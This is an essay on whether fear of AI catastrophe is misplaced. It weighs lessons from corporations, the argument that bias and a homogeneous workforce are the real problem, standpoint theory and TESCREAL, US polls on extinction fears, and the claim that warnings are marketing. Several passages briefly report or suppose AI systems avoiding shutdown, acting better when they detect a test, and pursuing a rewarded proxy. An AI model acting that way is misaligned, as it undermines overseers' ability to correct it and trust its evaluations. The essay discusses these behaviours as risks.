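It is also unclear whether AI systems still fit the description. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, called it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They see the models as ways of organising what people have written, closer to a library than to a mind. This explains well where a model's abilities come from, but it covers less of what happens when a company connects the model to tools and lets it work on a task by itself. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several leading models avoided being switched off, though confusion about their instructions may explain much of this. The argument about loss of control also doesn't assume that an AI would resent being enslaved, since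 the paperclip machine in Bostrom's thought experiment has no feelings.

### What the record with corporations predicts about AI

People have about two centuries of experience with large companies, and some of it should carry over to AI. It suggests that AI systems will exploit whatever proxy their makers reward, that the makers will often know about it and carry on, and that the owners of profitable systems will try to influence the rules. Chiang finds calls for friendly AI ironic because society couldn't get Facebook to serve the public. If he is right about Facebook, that is some evidence that society will also struggle with AI, which is a reason for more work on the problem.

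Some of the record is good. Stross credits regulation with making cars safer. He points out that brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. Governments also banned leaded petrol and the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* grants that firms have added a great deal of value in pursuing profit. An imperfect proxy such as profit can still point in roughly the right direction most of the time.

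AI could be much more dangerous than companies, even though companies haven't killed everybody. Companies have been held back by rivals of about the same speed and intelligence, by laws that can send managers to prison, and by employees who have to live on the same planet. A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits. No company has ever been superintelligent, so we can't tell from the history of companies how such an AI would behave.

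Some of the differences between AI systems and companies work in people's favour. Developers can at least try to test an AI system thousands of times before releasing it, and to edit a copy to remove a tendency to deceive. Nobody can do either with a company. The ease of copying and editing that alarms Bostrom also makes AI easier to test, provided that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does outside them.

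The least encouraging part of the record is how slowly the rules came. The European Union didn't require websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, until 2011. Stross thinks the rule would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996. He quotes Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, as saying in 1995 that five years' worth of change was happening online every year, so a delay of 15 to 18 years was more like 75 to 90. By 2011, websites had found other ways to track people. With cars, governments had decades to learn from accidents, and each accident killed so few people that nearly everyone could still debate the next rule.

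## The argument that the real problem is bias and a homogeneous workforce

In a June 2016 New York Times article, Kate Crawford called the hand-wringing over machines becoming smarter than people a distraction. She complained that warnings like those of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. She argued that developers were already building sexism and racism into software, and that this might be making inequality worse at work, at home and in the courts.

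Most of her examples in The New York Times (2016) involved photos or cameras. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, Nikon's cameras had misread Asian people as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's web cameras had trouble recognising people with dark skin. Her most serious example was software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found it twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly flag white defendants as low risk. Boing Boing's post on the article also mentioned hiring, policing and terrorist watchlists.

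Crawford called the camera errors "fundamentally a data problem". A system trained mostly on photos of white people will be worse at recognising everyone else. Engineers often choose the photos, which is how she connected the software's faults to the people who make it. She repeated the distraction claim that October in the journal *Nature*, with the legal scholar Ryan Calo. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

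The same year Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, went to a big AI conference in Barcelona and counted six Black people, roughly one attendee in a thousand. Black in AI, the organisation she then helped to create, includes her in the six, though other accounts don't. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) quotes her Facebook post about it. She was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community", not about machines taking over the world, and thought that a field which excluded so many people would benefit a few and harm a great many. This is milder than Crawford's claim, since Gebru did not call other people's worries a distraction. By 2018 she was calling the lack of diversity a crisis that people should treat as extremely urgent.

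*Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that discrimination in the AI workforce and bias in AI products are two versions of the same problem, so nobody can fix one without fixing the other.

This argument is right only if AI companies hire from a narrow group, and people in that group overlook faults that others would notice, and so choose poor data and skip useful tests. It also requires that the resulting systems work worse for people unlike their makers and do them real harm. If any of these claims is false, hiring different people would not fix the systems, though it could still be fairer to the people who want the jobs.

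### Who works in AI

Women are a minority in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, identified about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and 28% of them were women. None of the countries in the data, which leave out China, comes close to parity, and in almost all of them the ratio has been flat since 2010. *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) reports hiring figures from LinkedIn.

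| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI research staff at Google, 2018 | 10% | West and colleagues |
| AI research staff at Facebook, 2018 | 15% | West and colleagues |
| Authors at leading AI conferences, 2019 report | 18% | West and colleagues |
| US authors and inventors in AI, 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
| New US PhDs in AI software subjects, 2024 | 31% | Stanford HAI |
| US hires into jobs that need AI skills, 2025 | 26% | Burleigh |
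| "Member of technical staff" jobs, 2026 report | 18% | Burleigh |
| Top technology posts at AI companies in 27 countries, 2026 report | 13% | Burleigh |

The rows describe different groups of people, so the difference between 18% of conference authors and 28% of authors and inventors does not show progress. The LinkedIn rows may also be inexact. West and colleagues distrusted an earlier estimate based on LinkedIn profiles because it relied on self-reported skills and on genders guessed from first names.

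The phrase "white guy problem" in Crawford's headline describes the field's gender makeup better than its racial makeup. Stanford HAI found that white students earn a smaller share of American AI software degrees than of American degrees overall, except at PhD level, while Asian students earn a larger share. Two thirds of the master's graduates in these subjects, and 55% of the new PhDs, were not US residents. There are few Black and Latino students at any level. Black employees made up 2.5% of Google's workforce in the figures West and colleagues used, and 5.7% in a Fortune report (2025), which describes the company's leadership as largely Asian and white.

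These numbers may soon be harder to follow. According to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), dozens of companies have cut back their diversity programmes, deleted old diversity reports or closed whole teams.

### What people notice

In *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (The New York Times, 2018), Joy Buolamwini recalled programming a robot as a student and finding that it could not detect her face. She used her white roommate's face to finish the assignment. As a graduate student at MIT, she had to wear a white mask for another system to detect her. A white student using the same software would probably not have noticed the problem.

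Deborah Raji was 21 and working at Clarifai, a start-up in New York, when she looked through the faces it used to train its software. More than 80% were white, and more than 70% of those were male. Clarifai was also training a filter for pornography, using pornographic images and harmless stock photos. White people dominated only the stock photos, so the filter was learning to identify Black people as pornographic. Metz writes that the problem was obvious to Raji, who is Black, but not to the rest of the company.

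These stories are good evidence that a person's background can help them spot a fault. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because reporters write about the people who noticed. Metz's article would not include a Black engineer who trained a system on the same photos and saw nothing wrong, or a white engineer who quietly replaced the photos.

Some data is also skewed by its source, not by anyone's choice at the company. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 images, contained only 7% Black faces. West and colleagues trace this to the news media of the early 2000s, which supplied the pictures and mostly featured white men. A diverse team using the same sources would have collected the same faces, unless someone on it had thought to check the proportions.

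An employee who notices a fault may not be able to do much about it. Google hired Gebru to help lead its work on ethical AI, and in 2020 she co-wrote a paper on how language systems, including one behind Google's search engine, can show bias against women and people of colour. By her account, a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She said she would resign unless the company explained why, and it accepted her resignation at once. Google later removed Margaret Mitchell, who had built the team, and said that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. Google had employed people who noticed faults, but lawyers and communications staff vetted its research papers, and hiring more people like Gebru and Mitchell would not have changed that review system.

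### Biased programmers or biased data

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether the programmers or the data cause the bias. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the sort of facts found on a job application. The programs then made a total of 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers already knew from an international test.

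The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first group got data from an unrepresentative sample of the population, and the second got representative data. The third got the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample. The researchers also tested whether the programs' predictions changed when applicants differed only in gender.

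The flawed data caused most of the bias. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers who had it working longer hours and responding more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most didn't, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who had only seen the reminder.

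Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. The same was true of engineers who showed little unconscious bias on a psychological test. This is a serious problem for the idea that programmers' own prejudices end up in their code.

The experiment is less of a problem for Raji's story, because its engineers had to use the data they were given, whereas Raji's contribution at Clarifai was to look at the data and object to it. If a workforce matters mainly because it decides which data to collect, an experiment that supplies the data cannot detect the effect. The sample also included few Black or Latino engineers. Women made up 29% of the engineers, but only about 5% were Black or Latino, which is roughly 20 people, or five in each experimental group. Finding no evidence of a difference among so few people is only weak evidence that there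 is none. Cowgill and colleagues think that biased data and biased programmers probably both contribute, and they warn that their results may not hold in other settings.

West, the lead author of *Discriminating Systems*, would not be very surprised by the main result. She told CNBC, in a remark the AI Now Institute reprints, that discrimination by algorithms is "about much more than just bias on the part of engineers", or even in datasets, because it reflects wider inequality. If she is right, a more diverse workforce would do less to reduce this discrimination than her report suggests by treating bias and the lack of diversity as a single problem.

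### What the systems do, and to whom

Gender Shades, a landmark 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photo. Existing collections of faces contained mostly light-skinned men, so the two researchers assembled a new one with a better balance of gender and skin tone. Halmi, in *Role Models in AI*, gives the headline result as an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The 34.7% was IBM's, the highest of the three systems, and Microsoft's rate for darker-skinned women was about 21%.

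A company can miss a gap that large if it looks only at average accuracy. Suppose it tests a system on 1,000 faces, of which 50 belong to darker-skinned women. The system misclassifies 35% of those women and 1% of everyone else. That is about 27 mistakes, so the company can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97%. If half the faces had belonged to darker-skinned women, the same system would have scored 82%. Whoever picks the test photos therefore decides whether anyone sees the problem, and a uniform team seems most likely to go wrong at this step.

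In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's face-analysis service, which the company was marketing to the police. It mistook women for men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, and it made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. An Amazon executive replied that the researchers had not used the service as intended. In June 2020 Amazon barred the police from using it for at least a year.

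Other audits from that period found unequal treatment beyond face recognition. West and colleagues describe a study of a commercial algorithm that helps decide which patients get extra care. White patients were far more likely to get it than Black patients in similar health. In another study, researchers placed job adverts on Facebook and asked for the same audience each time, but Facebook's system showed lumber jobs mostly to white men, supermarket cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black users. Advertisers had not intended this skew and could have been unaware of it.

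These audits describe systems that were on sale up to 2019, so their error rates may no longer hold. They are strong evidence that the harm was real, but they measured only what the systems did. Because none of them compared products made by uniform teams with products made by mixed ones, they provide almost no evidence about who caused the harm.

Uber's face recognition security check failed to recognise some drivers who were going through gender transition, so Uber suspended their accounts and they could not work. But equal accuracy would not always help. The writer Zoé Samudzi, whom West and colleagues quote, argued that it is not progress to make Black people equally visible to software that the police will use against them. West and colleagues therefore think some systems should not be built, however well they work.

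### Bias as a form of misalignment

Even if every step in the argument were true, it would give no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. A team drawn evenly from the whole world could still reward an AI system for a poor proxy and get a system that pursues the proxy. The agent that learned to run to the coin's old position would presumably have learned the same thing whoever trained it. Changing who gets hired in California would also leave a lot of AI development unchanged, since Stanford HAI counts 30 notable models from China in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States.

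Biased systems often fail in ways that people who worry about catastrophe would recognise, so the two problems are closer than the word "distraction" implies. Amazon once built an experimental tool to rank job applicants. It wanted good employees, but it trained the tool on its past preferences, which were only a proxy for quality. The tool began to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" and applicants from women's colleges. Engineers made it treat those terms as neutral, but they could not be sure that it would not discriminate in some other way, and the company abandoned it. Clarifai's filter failed more like the coin agent. Skin colour was correlated with pornography in the filter's training, just as one spot was correlated with the coin in the agent's, and the filter learned to respond to skin colour instead of pornography.

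Both cases arguably count as misalignment, although it is a stretch to say that a photo filter has goals. They also show how tempting it is to treat only the symptom. Metz notes that the easiest fix for Google's photo app was to remove "gorilla" as a category. That prevents the insulting label without teaching the system to tell people from gorillas.

The likeness between bias and misalignment does not extend to the danger of losing control. Amazon stopped using its hiring tool when it lost confidence in it, and the tool had no reason or means to prevent this. Instrumental convergence applies to agents that plan, and a system that ranks CVs does not plan. Some discrimination is also not misalignment. If an employer wants to hire fewer women and buys software that rejects them, the software is doing what its user intended.

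Still, anyone who worries about catastrophe should find the audits alarming. Crawford presented failures of this kind as a reason to worry about something other than superintelligence, but they are at least as good a reason to worry about the people who might build it. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of money and skilled staff, yet they sold products with huge faults that a few researchers exposed with a set of photographs. If companies missed a fault so easy to find, or found it and sold the product anyway, there is less reason to trust their assurances about faults that are much harder to detect.

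### Whether a uniform field shares blind spots

Cowgill and colleagues' experiment gives some support to Gebru's worry about groupthink. Women in the experiment wrote programs that were no less biased than the men's, but two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman were. Averaging the predictions of a mixed pair therefore gave better results than averaging those of two men.

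The gain comes from errors cancelling out. Suppose each programmer's predictions are typically off by 10 points. If two programmers' errors are unrelated, the average of their predictions is typically off by about 7.1 points. In general, the typical error of the average is 10 × √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5 the typical error is 8.7 points, and with a correlation of 1 it stays at 10.

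The same logic applies to a group deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. Five reviewers who would all overlook the same flaw are not much better than one. But the experiment was about predicting maths scores, and gender may not divide people's judgements about dangerous AI in the same way. Perhaps it matters more whether the reviewers all studied the same subject or own shares in the company. Gebru's complaint about insularity would apply even to a very diverse team if its members all believed the same things about AI.

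### Where the technical work differs

Engineers who want to reduce bias can usually measure it. They divide people into groups, compare error rates, and improve the data or model until the gap closes. If a photo classifier has an error rate of 31%, an auditor who tests it on 100 photos will see about 31 mistakes. The classifier also cannot detect when it is being tested, so it will process a customer's photos much as it processed the auditor's.

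Dangerous behaviour by an AI agent may be far rarer. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one out of every 10,000 tasks, on average. There is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests would reveal nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If customers then gave the agent a million tasks, it would cause serious harm about 100 times. Cutting unfair rejections by nine tenths would be a great success for a hiring tool, but even one failure might be too many for an agent that could cause a disaster.

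A capable agent might also realise it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would make even a million tests without a failure less reassuring. More balanced data about people would do little to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. Researchers have to work on that behaviour directly, as the Google DeepMind team did when it explained to models how or why to shut down, and they need environments that an agent cannot leave. These measures do not make a system fair, because a hiring tool that obeys every instruction and shuts down on request can still discriminate against women.

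Research on bias and research on AI safety both need access to the system, and companies often refuse it. Crawford complained in 2016 that nobody outside the company could explain the skewed predictions about defendants because it kept its formulas secret. West and colleagues wanted trials before release, independent audits and continued monitoring for systems used in sensitive areas, and a safety researcher could ask for the same things. Buolamwini could test IBM's service from outside with her own photographs, but a researcher who wants to know whether an agent would behave differently when nobody is watching will often need to see how the company trained it. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

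## Whether AI catastrophe is a worry of privileged men

There is a serious argument behind Kate Crawford's remark that affluent white men fear an "apex predator". A rich man in California is unlikely to lose a job, a loan or his liberty because of a faulty algorithm. He has little to fear from AI unless it becomes powerful enough to threaten everybody, so he worries about that. For people who already face bias, "the threats are here", in the words Boing Boing reproduced.

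The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites a 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel's army was using an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked those people so that the army could bomb them at home, usually at night with their families there. People living there would find it odd to hear AI described as a future danger, since it already endangers them.

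The strongest version of the argument is that rich men focus on catastrophe because they face little other danger from AI, not because they are lying or stupid. In a hypothetical case, a wealthy engineer has a 1% chance of suffering serious harm from ordinary AI over the next ten years, a poor tenant has a 30% chance, and each has a 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Catastrophe then makes up five sixths of the engineer's danger from AI, but only one seventh of the tenant's. The tenant will naturally be baffled that the engineer talks about little else.

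Neither the engineer nor the tenant is wrong about the 5%, and they differ only in their priorities. The argument works best for extinction, which would kill the engineer too. In a smaller catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with AI's help, money would buy a remote house and a good doctor, so the tenant would probably fare worse. Poor people therefore have at least as much reason as rich ones to want it prevented.

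### Standpoint theory

The argument is based on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1980s, partly from Marx's ideas about workers and owners. According to the theory, a person's social position affects what they notice, and people with little power often see things that powerful people miss. A servant has to understand the master to get by, for example, while the master needs to know very little about the servant. In careful versions of the theory, being poor or female doesn't automatically make somebody right. Harding advised researchers to start their questions from the lives of people at the bottom of society.

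Joy Buolamwini's experience fits the theory well, since face detection software failed on her face but worked on her white roommate's. Another example comes from the early years of AI, when researchers considered chess a good test of human-like intelligence, a choice that says a lot about them according to the British magazine Prospect. Founders from another profession, such as nursing, might have chosen a different test.

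Standpoint theory is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because nobody has yet lived at the mercy of a superintelligence. The people best placed to see any early signs are probably those who test the most capable models and watch some of them get around a shutdown. The theory might be a reason to listen to Jacob Coxon, the 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic, and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%.

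The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to the news media's choice of experts. According to the magazine, reporters believe almost anything that people in the industry tell them, and ignore critics or label them sceptics. Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise". She has a point, because someone who knows how a model behaves in a test may know very little about armies or epidemics, and a military expert may have no idea whether a model will resist shutdown.

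Calling fear of AI catastrophe "a worry of privileged men" conflates three groups made up of different people: those who first argued that the risk was real, those who work on it now, and those who share the fear.

### Who first made the case

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have the most specific theory about this. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they traced the pursuit of human-level AI, and the fear of it, to a bundle of ideologies that they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

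- Transhumanism: using technology to improve human bodies and minds.
- Extropianism: an especially optimistic form of transhumanism from the late 1980s and 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: the belief that superintelligence will soon transform the world, and that people should help this go well.
- Cosmism: the hope of spreading through space and merging with machines.
- Rationalism: a mostly online movement, built around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, that tries to think more clearly.
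- Effective altruism: a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available.
- Longtermism: the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

Gebru and Torres connect the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction both assume that an all-purpose AI is coming and will decide humanity's future. They would prefer developers to build systems with a narrow purpose, which engineers can test properly.

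Some of this history is right. Mark O'Connell spent months among these people about a decade ago and describes them in The Irish Times as a small but vocal group whose figurehead was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long associated with transhumanism. Many of them worked in AI. Effective altruist donors later funded much of the early AI safety research.

Torres had been using the term before the article came out, and critics had already responded to it. In 2023 James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the theory to a conspiracy theory and argued that it overlooked a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Another problem is that the theory groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while some transhumanists want it as soon as possible. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides expect superintelligence,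 but then the theory would explain only why they expect it, not why some of them fear it.

Histories that trace the worry to the extropians also leave out earlier sources. Alan Turing said in 1951, decades before anyone used that name, that people should expect machines to take control eventually. The British state prosecuted him for homosexuality the next year, so he doesn't fit the description of a man with nothing else to worry about. *Prospect* traces the fear back to *Frankenstein* and to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity. That story might well frighten a factory owner, but it is also about how factory owners treat people, and Čapek called the workers robots after the Czech word for indentured labour.

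Even a completely accurate history of the ideas behind the worry about AI catastrophe would not show that the danger is unreal, since judging a claim false because of its origins is the genetic fallacy. Ideology can still affect how much weight people give a small risk. Suppose that 8 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save 8 billion future lives on average, as many as there are people alive today, and hardly any present harm could outweigh that. Critics who reject longtermism have good reason to object to priorities that rest on this calculation. But somebody who cares only about people alive now would still value the same cut at 8 million lives, so the worry doesn't depend on longtermism.

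### Who works on it now

Effective altruism is one of the main groups that AI safety recruits from, and its community survey gives a rough picture of its members. In 2022, about two thirds of respondents were men and about three quarters were white. Slightly under 30% were women, close to the 28% that Stanford HAI found among American AI authors and inventors.

This is an imperfect guide, because people chose whether to fill in the survey, most effective altruists don't work on AI, and many safety researchers aren't effective altruists. Still, news coverage shows a similar pattern. Prospect's article on the alarm of September 2026 mentions Coxon, Hubinger, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Stephen Hawking, Nate Soares and Geoffrey Hinton as people who have warned of the danger, all of them men. Some women hold important positions in the field, but too few to change the proportion. Beth Barnes founded METR,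 which tests what AI systems can do, and Katja Grace leads AI Impacts.

Many of the best-known critics are women, including Crawford, Gebru, Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Bender, while the people arguing publicly on the other side are mostly men. Women in general may still share the fear of AI catastrophe.

### Who shares the fear

Most Americans worry about AI catastrophe to some degree. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people in late September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Earlier that month, Politico asked 2,064 adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Common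 Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That includes 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a share that was the same on the left and the right, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

The percentages are lower when people are asked about extinction rather than concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction"; 16% picked robots or AI, and 55% picked nuclear war. Respondents who were somewhat concerned about AI could still have left it out if they thought three other causes were likelier. Both polls also came before Coxon's resignation, so wording may not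 fully explain the lower percentages.

The Nation quotes a figure from the data scientist David Shor, that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The magazine doesn't give the poll's name, date or sample size. Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, published a set of survey results that spring, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), but none of its questions is about survival. The 64% in that document is the share of people who think that things in America are rigged for the elite. Shor may have been quoting a later poll. Shor's 64% is close to Politico's 63%, but it adds little without a known question and sample.

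The next table compares groups on three questions. The YouGov figures come from the extinction question, and Blue Rose Research asked 8,559 people in January 2026 whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development. The last column comes from *AI Crosstabs* (2026) by AIPI, an advocacy group that asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 whether they supported a formal safety review of the most advanced models before release.

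| Group | Picks AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | Pessimistic about AI's development (Blue Rose Research) | Supports formal safety review (AIPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 39% | 69% |
| Women | 17% | 43% | 61% |
| White | 16% | 44% with a degree, 43% without | 70% |
| Black | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 36% | 61% |

Only the first column is about extinction, and it shows almost no difference between men and women. YouGov surveyed 488 men and 640 women, so the one-point gap has a margin of error of about six points after accounting for weighting. If men were far more worried than women, the poll would probably have shown it. The racial groups are smaller (145 Black and 178 Hispanic respondents), so the poll could have missed moderate racial differences.

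Only the income results in the YouGov poll lean the way the critics would expect. Among people with family incomes under $50,000, 15% picked AI, compared with 21% of those with $100,000 or more. The margin of error on that six-point gap is about eight points, so the gap may well be due to chance.

White respondents in the Blue Rose Research figures were about ten points more pessimistic than Black respondents, which gives some support for describing the worriers as white, but nothing in the figures supports describing them as men. Pessimism about AI's development might be about jobs rather than extinction, though, and the same caution applies to other polls on general attitudes. Two of those polls found the opposite of what we would expect if dislike of AI came from privilege. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces, negativity towards AI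 fell as education rose. Fox News (2026) found that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, making them one of the more hostile groups.

For *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how much they worried about 16 possible problems, from job losses and discrimination to superintelligence, and averaged each person's answers. Social class, household income and education did not predict how worried people were, while being a woman predicted slightly more worry. The demographic traits in the analysis, which did not include race, together explained only 8% of the variation. People who worried about any one problem also tended to worry about the others, so the public does not divide neatly into people who fear discrimination and people who fear superintelligence.

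In a YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about some technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of Americans overall. The question didn't specify AI, but if such fears were a product of Silicon Valley, the gap should be larger.

The political trend also counts against the critics, most of whom write from the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

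The polls show that fear of AI catastrophe is common in the United States among women as well as men, and among poor people as well as rich ones. But all of these polls are American. A family on $40,000 a year in Ohio is well off by world standards, and its answers are a poor guide to what people think in Lagos or Gaza.

A critic could also reply that the public got the fear from experts. The September 2026 polls came within weeks of frightening headlines. The open letter asking for a pause was only a few weeks old in April 2023, when 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The critic may well be right, but people also learned about the hole in the ozone layer from a small number of scientists. The number of worried people also does not prove that they are right. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*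 warns against treating majority opinion as a good proxy for reality here.

The best version of the privilege argument was about priorities, and polls support that version more. In the survey that Jain discusses, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, or roughly one in fourteen of the people who expect extinction. Perhaps the others don't really believe it, or think nothing can stop it. Or they may have more immediate worries, such as paying rent, as a standpoint theorist would predict. A poll comparing how rich and poor people who expect extinction rank AI would help separate these explanations.

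### Who chooses the dangers and the remedies

A narrow group can be right about a danger and still make bad decisions about it for everyone else. The polling does not refute this objection, and people who fear catastrophe can make it too. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed banning superintelligence, complained in September 2026 that "a handful of the richest people in the world" make virtually all the decisions about AI. The public seems to have similar doubts. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

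Researchers' backgrounds may affect which dangers they choose to study. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Researchers who spend most of their time on loss of control are therefore working on what most of the public considers the lesser worry. They might be right to, because the public has had little chance to see what agents can do and a field can't set its agenda by vote. But if nearly everyone in the field has a similar background, fewer people are likely to ask whether they chose a problem because it is the most dangerous or because it is the most interesting to people like them.

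Gaza shows what such a group could miss. A lot of technical safety work aims to make AI do what its developers and users intend, and by Abraham's account, Lavender was already doing that. The Nation calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and wants governments to nationalise the companies and agree on controls like those for nuclear arms. It also wants to punish people who commit war crimes with AI, because controlling the weapon doesn't help if the person controlling it is the problem. People who start by worrying that AI will disobey may never consider that remedy.

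The people a remedy is supposed to protect may also want something its designers don't expect. When AIPI asked who should set safety standards for the most advanced models, white respondents preferred the government to the companies by 67% to 20%, while Black respondents split almost evenly, 41% to 40%. With 185 Black respondents, the difference between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

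One possible reason is distrust of the Trump administration, since 88% of the Black respondents disapproved of President Trump. But 94% of Democrats also disapproved of him, and Democrats still preferred government standards by 67% to 23%. Perhaps some Black respondents were thinking of how government agencies have used surveillance and policing, although AIPI's questions can't confirm that. If so, they would have good reason to ask who would run the safety review and what else the government could do with its access to the models.

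## The argument that warnings of extinction are marketing

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and some of those leaders say that their own products could wipe out humanity. A popular explanation is that these warnings are marketing, because investors will pay a lot for a share in a machine powerful enough to end the world.

### How a warning could help a company

The full explanation starts with an executive who says that AI might escape human control. Listeners conclude that the company's technology is far more powerful than ordinary software. Investors put in money, and journalists and politicians begin to treat the company's staff as the people who best understand the danger. When a government decides to regulate AI, it asks those staff what the rules should be, and the rules end up suiting the company.

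In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). For instance, a critic who complains that online adverts can control people's minds has believed the advertising company's own sales pitch. The term applies most naturally to outsiders who believe too much of what a company tells them. The argument that extinction warnings are marketing goes further, because it accuses the company of spreading the fear itself.

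In a 2023 social media thread quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the linguist Emily Bender argued that "AI doomerism" is itself hype, since software that could take over the world must be amazing. Two years later, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con: How to fight Big Tech's hype and create the future we want* (reviewed in Bishop 2025, *AI will kill us/save us*). According to Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, the book tries to expose talk of existential risk as a scam and describes AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents things.

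The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' behaviour "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes the warnings look absurd, but it also shows that most companies would lose customers by issuing them. The marketing theory therefore requires AI to be more like a weapon, whose destructive power is part of what the buyer pays for. The Contrarian makes this comparison, remarking that weapons manufacturers and cult leaders have profited from predictions of apocalypse before.

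### The same charge from the White House

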